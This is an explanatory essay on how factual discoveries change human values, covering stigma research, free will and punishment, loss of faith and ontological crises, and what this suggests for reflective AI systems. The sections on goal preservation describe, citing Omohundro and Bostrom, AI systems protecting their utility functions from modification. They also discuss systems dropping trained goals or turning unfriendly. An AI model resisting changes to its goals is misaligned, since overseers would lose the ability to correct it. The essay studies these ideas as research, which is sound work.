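# How scientific discoveries have changed human values, and what this predicts for AI

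## How a discovery about facts can reach a value

Since the nineteenth century, the sciences have redescribed much of human life in physical terms. Neuroscientists explain pleasure partly by the chemistry of the brain, and they have recorded brain activity that precedes conscious decisions. Geneticists trace some of the differences between people to their DNA. None of these findings contains an instruction about what to want, but people have often expected them to change moral attitudes, for instance by making punishment milder or love less precious. Psychologists, historians and philosophers have studied whether they do. Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also have reason to study this, because an AI system with goals may come to understand the world, and itself, far better than it did when it acquired those goals.

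Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, illustrated the problem with a story about a robot that has to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its picture of the world contains household objects, people and pets, with some school-level physics and crude psychology to predict how they behave. Its goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable that state is. One day a prankster replaces the robot's picture of the world with modern particle physics. The new picture is more accurate, but it has no coins in it. The utility function only works on objects with a shape and a colour, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

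An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a mind uses to describe the world, and an *ontological shift* is a change in that set, for example from souls to brains. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goals refer to things that its new picture of the world no longer contains. The phrase comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which gives the example of a machine that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. When the machine adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly bounded, it is no longer obvious which states of the world it should prefer. De Blanc sketches a mathematical procedure for translating the old goal into the new terms. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal by the machine's own sensor readings, which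 stay the same whatever the machine believes about the world. He rejects this because the builders care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the machine might learn to manipulate.

De Blanc adds that humans face such crises too. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives loss of faith as a clear example, since a believer's goals came from a particular view of life and may stop making sense without God. Dai doubts that this is much of a crisis, because a world of gods, people and dumb matter is very like the same world without the gods, whereas particle physics replaces everything in the old picture. He is right that physics replaces more, but the amount replaced seems a poor guide to what happens to values. People learn in school that tables and friends consist of atoms, and their values stay the same. (Dai's explanation is that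 they keep their everyday picture and consult the physics only when they need it.) A believer loses only one thing, but a whole way of life may have depended on it. It also matters whether the old thing turns out to consist of something else or not to exist. With patience, a programmer could write a routine that picks out coins among the particles, but not one that picks out souls if there are none.

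### Changed values and changed beliefs

Someone who gives up a practice after a discovery has not necessarily given up a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains why with the example of exercise, which is good because it promotes health. A person asked what is good about health may name some further good, or may end the questioning by replying that being healthy just is a good way to be. A *final value* is something wanted for its own sake, as health is for the person who gives the second reply. An *instrumental value* is something wanted because it leads to something else that is wanted, as exercise does.

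Suppose a woman runs every morning for her health, reads in a study that running damages the knees, and stops. She still cares about her health, and only her belief about what running does has changed. Now suppose her sister stops running in the same week because she no longer cares about staying fit. A neighbour who saw both women stop could tell the two cases apart only by finding out what each woman would do if the facts were different. If the study turned out to be wrong, the first woman would start running again, but her sister would not.

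Much of the evidence about science and values comes from asking people how they would treat someone else. A questionnaire might ask whether they would be willing to work with someone who has schizophrenia. If willingness drops after people read that schizophrenia is a brain disease, they may have come to care less about the patient, or they may care just as much as before but now expect danger. Either change would produce the same score.

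### Five routes from a finding to an attitude

A discovery about facts can reach an attitude in at least five ways.

1. It can remove something that the value presupposed. A man who fasts because God commands it stops believing in God.
2. It can show that a standing value covers a new case. A cook who would never hurt an animal that feels pain reads that lobsters feel pain.
3. It can change what people think others control. A father who is angry with his son for drinking learns that genes contribute to alcoholism.
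4. It can explain where the value came from. A woman who distrusts foreigners reads that such distrust once protected her ancestors from infection, and wonders whether she has any better reason for it.
5. It can give new means to old ends. Parents who always wanted their daughter's seizures to stop hear of a drug that stops them, and now think it wrong to leave her untreated.

The man who fasts and the woman who distrusts foreigners each have a final value at risk. The cook and the parents still want what they wanted before, though their conduct may change a great deal. The father could belong to either group. If he already believed that nobody deserves anger for what he cannot help, he has only learned that this applies to his son. If the finding persuades him that nobody controls anything, it removes an assumption that blame depends on, and he is in the same position as the man who fasts.

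### Attribution theory and essentialism

Psychologists have two theories about how biological explanations affect attitudes, and they predict opposite effects. *Attribution theory* holds that people blame others less for what they think those others could not control. In 1988 Bernard Weiner and two colleagues asked people about ten stigmas. Participants saw the onset of physically based stigmas as outside the person's control, and felt more pity and more willingness to help. They saw mental and behavioural stigmas as controllable, and felt more anger. *Attributional analysis of reactions to stigmas* (Yeung, 2022) repeated the study with an analysis plan fixed in advance, and the results supported the original findings.

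Campaigners took up the idea, and the US National Alliance for Mental Illness has described schizophrenia as an illness like cancer or diabetes. Such campaigners hope that a biological explanation will lead people to hold patients less responsible, and that people who hold patients less responsible will reject them less. The review *Biogenetic explanations and public acceptance of mental illness* separates these two steps, and the first could be true without the second.

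*Essentialism*, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature that makes them what they are, is one reason the second might fail. People rarely have a definite idea of what this nature consists of. According to *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes*, they fill the gap with whatever their culture supplies, which was once Hippocrates' four humours and is now genes. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) describes how this way of thinking affects attitudes toward psychiatric patients. People who see the inner defect as something a person either has or lacks will see the patient as a different kind of person and keep away. If they think the defect is fixed, they will also expect the patient not to recover. And since people who think in essences tend to accept stereotypes about groups, they are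 more ready to believe that the mentally ill are dangerous.

On this account, a single sentence about brain chemistry can make a reader blame a patient less and fear him more. Loughman and Haslam concede that essentialism may not be needed to explain the fear. People who think self-control depends on the brain may infer that a patient with a brain disorder cannot control his actions, which makes him both less blameworthy and more frightening. If so, attribution theory is right about the psychology of control, and the campaigners were wrong to expect that people who blamed patients less would be more accepting of them.

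An experiment by Cheung and Heine (2015) shows both tendencies. They gave 132 Americans a story about Patrick, a student who stabs another person to death after a quarrel. A third of the participants read that Patrick had a genetic predisposition to answer provocation with violence, a third read that his upbringing had predisposed him to it, and a third read no explanation. Both explanations described a fourfold increase in the likelihood of violence. On scales from 0 to 6, readers of the genetic version rated Patrick as having less conscious control over his actions than readers with no explanation did (4.19 against 4.90) and as more likely to offend again (4.47 against 3.32). The prison sentences the two groups chose did not differ, so a study that asked only about sentencing would have missed these effects. Across this and two further studies, with 600 participants in all, people who thought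 Patrick lacked control tended to choose shorter sentences, while those who expected him to reoffend tended to choose longer ones.

### Reading an effect size

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert each result into an *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one score from its group's average). Cheung and Heine also asked how well an insanity defence would fit Patrick's case. Answers, again from 0 to 6, averaged 2.35 among readers of the genetic version and 1.11 among readers of the version about upbringing, a difference of 1.24 points. The standard deviation was about 1.85, so the effect size was 1.24 divided by 1.85, or 0.67. Psychologists write this number as *d*, or as *g* when they have corrected it for small samples, and by convention they call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium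 and 0.8 large.

The labels for effect sizes can mislead, because even a medium effect leaves two groups that mostly overlap. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the first group will score higher 50 times in 100 when there is no effect. With bell-shaped scores, an effect of 0.2 raises that to about 56 times, and a medium effect of 0.5 raises it to about 64.

### What each kind of evidence can show

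Surveys repeated over many years show how a population's attitudes change, but not why. *The Role of Genetic Explanations of Substance Use Disorders in Shaping Stigma* (Thijssen, Veeneman and colleagues, 2026) discusses American surveys about a person with alcohol use disorder. Between 1996 and 2018, the share of respondents who attributed the condition to genetics rose from 58% to 69%, and the share who attributed it to bad character rose from 49% to 65%. The second rise counts against the expectation that genetic explanations would replace moral condemnation, but the trend can't show whether condemnation would have risen further without them.

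Researchers can also survey people at one point in time to see whether those who believe in a biological cause are more lenient. If they are, the belief may have made them lenient. They may instead have been lenient first, perhaps because of a brother who drinks, and accepted an explanation that excused him. Or something else, such as education, may have produced both the belief and the leniency. Kvaale and Haslam (2016), in *Motivational orientations and psychiatric stigma*, argue that biological explanations carry both flattering and damaging meanings, so people's motives may influence how they interpret them.

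Only a randomised experiment can show whether an explanation changes people's attitudes or their attitudes lead them to favour the explanation. The researcher assigns the explanations at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference in attitude must come from what they read or from that chance. Thijssen and colleagues describe a study of 385 professionals who treat addiction in which the correlation and the experiment gave different results. Professionals who personally believed in a genetic cause blamed the patient less, but telling professionals that a particular patient had a genetic predisposition made no difference to how much they blamed that patient. Thijssen and colleagues think the message was too weak to shift expert opinion, which is plausible, though the same result would appear if forgiving professionals favoured genetic explanations.

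Experiments have weaknesses too. Nearly all those on addiction told participants either that genes caused the condition or that they did not, when in fact both genes and circumstances contribute. In one, the news articles meant to change people's beliefs failed to do so, so its finding of no effect on stigma means little. Participants react to a stranger described in a paragraph, with nothing at stake, and may give the answer that makes them look kind. Many experiments also compare a biological explanation with a psychological or social one, so they measure the difference between the two explanations' effects, not the effect of either alone. Random assignment also has limits. Cheung and Heine randomly assigned the explanation, but they could not assign the sense that Patrick lacked control, so the link between that sense and shorter sentences is a correlation.

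Historical cases have the real stakes and long time spans that experiments lack. Cheung and Heine mention two Italian courts that reduced the sentences of men charged with murder, partly because of genetic evidence, one by a year and the other from life imprisonment to 20 years. Such evidence can therefore influence real judges, but we can't tell from two cases how often it fails to, or what the same judges would have done without it. Larger episodes, such as a change in the law or in medical practice, are also hard to interpret because many other things were changing in the same decades.

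### Three views and their predictions for AI

People hold three broad views of how better knowledge affects values. Each implies something about a *reflective AI system*, one that examines its own goals and can change them or how it acts on them.

The first view is that values survive factual discoveries. In the online discussion *Which values are stable under ontology*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people kept valuing one another after learning that a person is a collection of atoms and not an immortal soul, and restated what they valued in the new terms. On this view, a reflective AI system would also restate its goals and keep pursuing them, which is desirable only if the goals were good to begin with.

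Others think that discoveries undercut values, either because the thing valued turns out not to exist or because the way the value arose gives no reason to trust it. Dai takes seriously the possibility that human values have no principled translation into the terms of physics. A system that came to understand how its training had produced its goals might abandon some of them, and it is unclear what it would do afterwards. The LessWrong entry considers an AI that can no longer make sense of the world at all and so threatens nobody, and another that reassesses its preferences and becomes very unfriendly.

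According to the third view, discoveries improve values, because bad values often rest on factual mistakes and weaken when those mistakes are corrected. A reflective AI system should then acquire better goals as it learns, though it is less clear whether people would agree that they were better. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a range of possibilities, from agents with different values coming to agree as their ontologies improve to those agents drifting further apart. Ngo has defended the view that they drift apart. If he is right, two AI systems could begin with nearly the same goals, learn the same facts, and end up with different goals.

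## The view that values survive discoveries

Thane Ruthenis concludes that real values are fully robust to ontological shifts (changes in our understanding of what the world is made of), because people went on valuing one another after they learned about atoms. When a discovery seems to destroy a value, he thinks either the valued thing still exists under a new description, or the person cared all along about something that went with it, or the supposed value was a rule of thumb for getting something else. Suppose a woman treasures her grandmother's gold ring, and a jeweller tells her that it is brass. She may find that she treasured it because her grandmother wore it, which is still true.

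One argument for this view is that agents can restate their old values in new terms. The other is that facts alone cannot refute a goal, because a goal is not a belief, and that an agent with a goal has a reason to protect it.

### Translating a utility function

*Value translation* means restating an old value in the terms of a new ontology. De Blanc's procedure does this for a simple kind of agent that has an old model of its surroundings and a new one it believes is more accurate. Each model consists of a finite set of states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and sensors, but only the old states have utilities.

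A hypothetical heating robot has an old model with two states, Cold and Warm. Turning the heater on makes the room Warm, and turning it off makes the room Cold. The thermometer reads low in Cold and high in Warm. The robot assigns a utility of 0 to Cold and 10 to Warm. It then acquires a new model with three states, none of which is defined in terms of warmth. In Slow, the air molecules move slowly. Fast-1 and Fast-2 are two arrangements of fast molecules. Turning the heater on leads to Fast-1 or Fast-2 with equal probability, and turning it off leads to Slow. The thermometer reads low in Slow and high in the other two.

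The robot now needs a map from each new state to an old one, or to several old ones with a probability for each, and a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc wants the maps to depend only on how the states behave, not on their names. With a good pair of maps, the robot can use either model in place of the other. To test a pair, the robot translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back. It then compares this result with the new model's direct prediction. It runs the same test in the other direction and also checks that matched states produce the same sensor readings.

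De Blanc measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If an outcome is certain under a model and the translated prediction gives it probability *p*, the divergence is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and infinite when *p* is 0. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

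For the heating robot, the best pair matches Slow with Cold and both Fast states with Warm. The return map sends Cold to Slow and divides Warm equally between Fast-1 and Fast-2. Suppose the room is in Slow and the robot turns the heater on. On the detour, Slow becomes Cold, the heater makes it Warm, and Warm becomes Fast-1 or Fast-2 with equal probability. The new model predicts the same result directly. Every other check also agrees, so the total is 0. A map that matched Slow with Warm would fail because it would predict a high reading where the new model makes a low one certain. The robot then carries over the old utilities, giving 0 to Slow and 10 to each Fast state, and goes on heating the room.

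De Blanc also tried the procedure on a harder case, in which an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and gradually improved them. The best result of ten runs matched the ends with the ends, and the second and fourth new squares with the second and third old ones. It split the middle square almost evenly between those two old squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Each new square's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. The old right end had a utility of 1 and the other old squares had 0, so the new right end gets 1 and the rest get 0. If the old utilities had been 0, 2, 6 and 10, the middle square would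 have got 0.503 × 2 + 0.496 × 6, or about 4.

This agrees with common sense, though de Blanc admits that the agent might also, less plausibly, stand one step short of the right end, because that is still the fourth square from the left. He also reports that the method would take too much computing for large models, and that the program found several local optima, meaning pairs of maps that no small change would improve. So an agent whose search ended at a poor translation might pursue a slightly different goal from then on without noticing.

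### When two translations fit equally well

More computing would not help if two translations were equally good. For example, a gallery robot might look after a single frame. In its old model, the frame is Empty, holds the Original, or holds a perfect Copy. The action "hang" puts one of the two pictures, chosen at random, into an empty frame and does nothing if the frame is full. "Take down" empties the frame. The robot's camera shows whether the frame is empty, but not which picture it holds. The state with the Original has a utility of 10, and the other two have 0.

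The robot's new model describes pictures as arrangements of pigment molecules. Its states are Empty, P and Q, and they behave exactly like the old three. The total mismatch is 0 whether the robot matches P with the Original and Q with the Copy, or the reverse. (Dividing P and Q equally between the two old pictures does worse. Although a second "hang" changes nothing, the translated prediction gives P only an even chance of still being in the frame, for a divergence of 0.69.) Suppose a curator tells the robot that P is on the wall. If the robot has matched P with the Original, P is worth 10 and the robot leaves it there. If it has matched P with the Copy, P is worth 0, and the robot takes it down and tries again to get Q.

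A person in the robot's place would ask which canvas the painter had touched. The answer would settle the matter if both models included that information, but neither does. The procedure can transfer a value to the new model only if the old model connected the valued thing to something that the new model also contains.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a connection is guaranteed. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them by different hidden quantities. The first agent can be sure that its concept is a function of the second agent's concepts if its own concept meets two conditions. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both. First, one measurement in any corner of a room is enough to find the temperature everywhere. Second, once we know the temperature, the exact motions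 of the molecules in one corner give us no further information about those in another. Any concept that fully explains why the two corners are alike must therefore determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only concepts meeting both conditions have this guarantee, though such concepts don't always exist.

Their theorem supports this view for warmth, but nobody has shown that friendship or justice meets its conditions. It also applies only where the old and new theories make the same predictions. Even then, it guarantees only that the second agent could express the first agent's concept, not that the second agent would care about it.

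### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that an agent that works out exactly which motions of molecules make up warmth should not conclude that warmth doesn't matter. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might conclude in horror that heat does not exist and that their nerves have been fooling them, or they might conclude that heat exists and consists of moving particles, as a sock exists and consists of threads. Yudkowsky recommends the second conclusion. When one thing turns out to consist of another, he argues, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first. If they feel nothing when they imagine moving particles, that is only because human emotions respond to the everyday picture of a warm coat.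 He suggests that they ask what they would value if they had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told them to be alarmed by it.

Some rescues are more complicated. People who had always valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fireplace as one thing would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Others might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. Yudkowsky thinks they should go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the mistaken theory and attach those feelings to the heat that exists, rather than search the universe for whatever most resembles caloric.

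Yudkowsky presents all this as advice about what people should do. He concedes that an agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth is just as consistent as one that values moving particles, so a confused person who wants only consistency could become either. He therefore appeals to the person's sense that ending up valuing nothing would not be sensible. This is a weak basis for a prediction about AI, because an AI system may not share that sense. Yudkowsky also points out that humans can't rewrite their own minds, so a man who has persuaded himself that warmth is worthless still has his old feelings, which may lead him to value it again. An AI system that could delete the corresponding goal would have nothing left to restore it.

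### Why facts alone do not refute a goal

The second argument for stability goes back to David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A man who learns that it is raining takes an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses Hume to support the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be much cleverer than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so his thesis could hold even if there are moral facts and a fully rational agent would act on them. A machine might have that skill and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp those facts.

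The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether a particular machine would keep its goals as it learned. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all advanced systems would try to keep their goals and would protect their utility functions from modification. Similarly, a father offered a pill that will make him happy but indifferent to his children will refuse it, because he judges the future by what he wants now. Bostrom makes the same argument but limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly revise its instrumental goals as it learns. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory and found that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve an agent's desires, even if those desires are picked at random.

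Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop a part of its utility function that takes up memory and will almost never matter. It might also want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. And people often let their values drift. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

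In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument itself. They conclude that instrumental rationality does not forbid giving up a goal, though they don't predict that AI systems will do so. In a version of their case, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. A critic replied that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue and chooses something she knows will prevent it.

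The reply seems right about Marian. If a blue wall is worth 10 to her on the first day, then pressing the button gains her 10 and leaving it alone gains her nothing. But this assumes that she judges the second day by the goal she has on the first. An agent could instead judge each day by the goal it will have on that day, and it would see no loss in forgetting the wall. Most human desires work like Marian's, and those of AI systems that learn from people may well too, but being rational doesn't require it.

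An agent determined to keep its goal still needs to know what that goal means after a discovery. However devoted the gallery robot is to the Original, its devotion won't tell it whether to protect P or Q. Bostrom notes in passing that an agent whose ontology changes might have to transpose its goals into the new one, citing de Blanc. So the second argument for stability depends on the first, because an agent can refuse a pill, but it has to translate its goals somehow once it has learned that its old picture of the world was wrong.

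Goals and beliefs are also probably less separate in people than Hume's picture suggests. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen points out that a friendship consists partly of memories, habits and a readiness to notice the friend in the street. If someone lost everything he knew about his friend, it is hard to see what would remain of his caring. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values apart from its knowledge. He also thinks a value has to take in new understanding to last. He compares a value that doesn't to a parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology. The parliament still exists, but power passes to people who understand the technology.

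### Loss of faith

Losing a religion is a harder test of this view than learning about atoms, because nothing in the former believer's new picture of the world corresponds to God. Suppose a woman fasts, prays and visits sick neighbours, and would say she does all three because God commands it. When she stops believing, she gives up fasting and prayer but still visits the neighbours.

Ruthenis would say that her final values have not changed. He compares the believer to a boy who comes home expecting the cake his mother promised to bake and finds that she was too busy to make it. The boy still likes cake, and has only learned that the world contains less of it than he hoped. Likewise, the woman would still value God if God existed. Whatever she valued only because God commanded it was instrumental, and she must also have cared about the neighbours for some other reason.

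His critics object that the boy never thought of the cake as what made everything else good. Many believers do think of God that way, and they can't remove him from their picture of the world without changing the rest. One critic argued that when such a person loses her faith, one agent dies and another takes over the same body. His evidence was that a committed believer cannot imagine herself without God and would not accept her unbelieving future self as her heir. Ruthenis replied that religions encourage people to think this way because it keeps them in the faith. He granted that such a crisis may change nearly all of a person's beliefs and instrumental values, but he thinks her final values guide how she rebuilds them.

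The goal-preservation argument gives the critics some support. Agents have reason to protect their final goals, but no reason to protect instrumental goals that rest on a mistake. A traveller on the wrong train, for example, wants someone to tell her. By this argument, if the woman at thirty dreaded losing her faith and avoided books that might weaken it, she was treating obedience to God as a final value. Ruthenis can answer that she was sure the books were wrong and feared they would mislead her. Her dread alone doesn't show whether Ruthenis or the critics are right.

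Yudkowsky discusses someone who believed that goodness is what God wants, and then stopped believing in God. She could despair, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or go back to the feelings she had before she built a theory on them. He finds the last option most appealing, and it fits the woman who still visits her neighbours. But he warns that if former believers threw out every conviction they had reached through a factual mistake, they might lose some of their best ones. For example, babies aren't born with the conviction that all people have equal rights, and it grew partly out of the belief that God had created all souls equal.

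Dai doubts that losing faith is a severe crisis, because little else in the believer's ontology has to change. A reader of his essay suggested that the effect on conduct could still be large, because some believers may rank God's wishes above everything else, so that their other preferences matter only when God is indifferent. Such a believer's other preferences might never have decided anything important. Once she stops believing, they decide everything, and she may have little idea what they are.

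### What would count against the claim

Ruthenis suggests that values might be *defined* as whatever survives an ontological shift. In that case nobody could find a counterexample. If a discovery made someone give up something she had seemed to want for its own sake, we would have to conclude that she had only wanted it as a means. A critic asked him about a robot that values only pleasure and learns that no being in its universe can feel anything. Ruthenis answered that such a universe is worthless to the robot, which he did not see as a problem for his view. His answer is consistent, but we can't use it to predict what the robot will do next.

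Researchers could test this claim if they classified people's values before the discovery. They could ask a large group of believers what they would still do if they became convinced that God did not exist. Someone who says she would keep visiting the sick would count as valuing her neighbours for their own sake. Some years later, part of the group will have lost their faith. Ruthenis would be wrong if many of these people had stopped caring about things that they had said they valued for their own sake and that still exist. The researchers would have to compare them with those who kept their faith, because values also change with age. Believers may also predict their own conduct badly, so observing what they do would be better than relying on what they say.

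Another test would be to reverse the discovery. If a former believer still has the values of someone who would serve God if he existed, she should want to serve him again if she regains her faith. If she came to believe again but no longer cared what God wanted, Ruthenis could not explain the change by her beliefs about the facts. One such case would prove little, because something else, such as ten years of marriage to an atheist, might have changed her as much as losing her faith did. An AI system would be easier to test. Researchers could change a belief in one copy, change it back an hour later, and compare its choices with those of an unaltered copy.

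## The view that discoveries undercut values

The woman who lost her faith still had her neighbours to care about, but a discovery may leave some other values with nothing to apply to. *Retribution* is punishment because the offender deserves it, apart from any good it does. Suppose a judge gives a murderer thirty years because she thinks he deserves them, and later comes to believe that nobody deserves anything. She may still want to lock murderers up to protect the public, but ten years might be enough for that. Ruthenis could say that the judge's values have not changed, since she would still give people what they deserved if they deserved anything, but she will no longer sentence anyone on that ground.

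### Free will and punishment

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, predicted that brain science would have this effect on the public at large. Their argument has four premises:

1. People punish mainly for retribution, and only partly to prevent crime.
2. People think that an offender deserves punishment only if he acted freely, and that he acted freely only if nothing outside his control determined what he did.
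3. Nobody acts freely in that sense. The laws of physics and the state of the world before a man's birth determine what he does, perhaps together with random events among particles, which he doesn't control either.
4. When people see the physical causes of an action in enough detail, they no longer think that the person who did it deserves punishment.

Greene and Cohen expected neuroscientists to supply that detail. They thought punishment would then be used to deter crime and contain dangerous people, and no longer serve as retribution. They also recommended this change.

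Greene and Cohen think detail matters because people seem to have one mental system for understanding objects and another for understanding minds. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel made a film in which a big triangle chases a little circle and bumps into it. Most viewers can't help seeing the triangle as trying to hurt the circle, and some call it a bully. A patient with damage to the amygdala, a brain area important for social understanding, described the film without any such terms. Greene and Cohen think that people blame only what they see as a mind, and that they picture a mind as a cause that has no cause of its own. On this view, once people can follow the physical causes of someone's behavior, they see an object and don't blame it.

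Greene and Cohen imagined a scanner that tracks every neuron, and a diner who watches a film of her own brain as she chooses between soup and salad. Neurons that push her toward soup appear in red and those that push her toward salad in blue, and she can find the moment when the blue ones outweigh the red. Greene and Cohen thought that jurors who had grown up with such films would see no point in asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage truly deserved to suffer for it.

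Greene and Cohen called this an empirical prediction that might fail. As facts about the brain accumulate, more people should develop moral intuitions that conflict with current practice. They set no deadline, so a defender can always say that the necessary brain scanners don't exist yet. But the prediction is about a trend, so it would be in doubt if the public learned a great deal of neuroscience and supported retribution as strongly as before. About twenty years later, *The Big Minority View* still described the ability to choose otherwise as the foundation of the justice system. Experimenters have also tested the idea more directly by giving people passages about brain science and asking them to sentence an offender.

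Most philosophers and legal theorists are *compatibilists*, who think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. On their view, a person acts freely when she acts rationally and without delusions, and showing that her brain caused the action doesn't show that she was unable to act this way. The legal scholar Stephen Morse argues that a lawyer who wants to excuse a defendant therefore has to show that the defendant could not reason properly. Showing that his brain caused the crime isn't enough, because brains cause everything that people do. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* likewise argues that responsibility never depended on the kind of free will that brain scientists claim to refute.

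Greene and Cohen agree with Morse about the law as written, but they deny that it matches what people care about. They support this with a story about Mr Puppet, who commits a murder during a drug deal. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he chose all of Mr Puppet's genes and scripted every important event in his life to make him turn out as he did, and that this method works 95% of the time. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so a court that followed Morse would hold him fully responsible. Greene and Cohen expect readers to find this unfair. But nobody chooses his own genes or upbringing, and the only difference Greene and Cohen can find between Mr Puppet and an ordinary murderer is that somebody planned Mr Puppet's genes and upbringing.

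*Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, suggests that Greene and Cohen have only the Mr Puppet case to show that ordinary people reject compatibilism. Among their other evidence is a remark by an expert on violent crime, who compared a brain-damaged offender to a composer with a bad orchestra, as if the offender were separate from his brain. But a figure of speech proves little, and the scientists who designed Mr Puppet may matter more than Greene and Cohen allow. A man who signs a bad contract because someone deceived him gets more sympathy than a man who misread it, though both made a mistake. Readers may likewise pity Mr Puppet because of what the scientists did to him. We could test this by telling other readers the same life story without the scientists.

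Greene and Cohen also concede that people may never stop feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. They compare this to learning that space is curved. People still treat space as flat in everyday tasks such as shopping, and need to account for the curvature only when launching spacecraft. Lasting anger at criminals is therefore consistent with their view, but sentencing laws that stayed as retributive as ever would be evidence against it.

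### Values that may have no translation

People could give up retribution and keep the rest of their values, but Dai's worry extends to almost everything they care about. He points out that people divide the world into themselves, other people and dumb matter, and value things according to these categories. In this picture, pain is like a label on the person who feels it, and a selfish person favours whoever has the label "me". Physics contains no such labels, so fully translating these values into physical terms would require specifying which movements of particles are pain and which particles are "me".

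The translation would also have to avoid looking arbitrary, because many people can't accept an arbitrary morality. Dai thinks there may be no translation that meets this standard, because evolution assembled the human picture of the world piece by piece. In that case, he writes, feelings of nihilism would be legitimate, though he grants that it may be too early for them.

One of his readers replied that the problem is too many translations, not too few. The gallery robot had two that fitted equally well, and we are left with none only if we insist that just one is correct. Another reader thought that people already have a translation from the world to a judgement, because the world produces a person's picture of it and the picture produces the judgement.

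These replies explain why physicists still love their children, but they are less help in situations that nobody has ever had to judge. Suppose a woman believes that every citizen should have an equal say, and a man makes a million copies of himself on computers. If he gets one vote, a million thinking beings have to share it, but if he gets a million, anyone with enough computers can win an election. Her picture of the world does not settle how many votes he should get, because it comes from a time when each voter had one body.

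Dai's argument is strongest in cases like this, and he mentions copies and merged minds himself. Even here, nihilism follows only for someone who can't accept a somewhat arbitrary rule. A voting age of eighteen is arbitrary, but few people conclude that voting is worthless. One reader of Dai's essay described being depressed for about two weeks after they stopped believing that the universe has a meaning. The reader recovered after deciding that it was enough to care about things because humans happen to work that way.

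Ngo, who started the discussion in which Ruthenis defended stability, gives a more specific list of values that may not last. His first example is a person who disapproves of betting and then learns to reason about uncertainty. She realises that taking a job, crossing a road and lending money to a friend are all bets of a kind, and that it is hard to go on avoiding bets when everything she could do is one.

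Ngo suspects that a better understanding of minds would have the same effect on other values. If people could copy minds, it would be unclear what it meant for a particular person to survive. If engineers could give minds any preferences, they could satisfy a billion preferences by building a billion beings who wanted only for stones to be hard. If happiness is the brain's response to things going better than expected, someone with accurate expectations would seldom feel it.

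His general reason is that human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as stand-ins for reproduction. These rules are messy, and people find it hard to keep caring about them once they understand them. In *Value systematization*, Ngo later described how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For instance, a man who had always been loyal to his friends might decide that loyalty was only a way of making people happy, and then desert a friend when that would make more people happy.

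One critic answered that betting is still a distinct category, since investing in a start-up is a bet and buying groceries is not, though both carry some risk. That seems right, because a difference of degree can still matter. Another critic said that happiness is not like the Tooth Fairy, because it helps explain what people do. Ngo grants that people might knowingly give up accurate beliefs to be happier. He worries more that happiness might not make sense to anyone who fully understood minds, much as some Buddhists regard it as an illusion. Nobody understands minds that well yet, so this worry is hard to assess.

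### Debunking a value by its origins

A *debunking argument* concludes that a belief or value is unjustified because of how it came about. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia), but you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true. According to *Debunking Moral Beliefs*, the right response to a successful debunking argument is to withhold judgement, not to believe the opposite.

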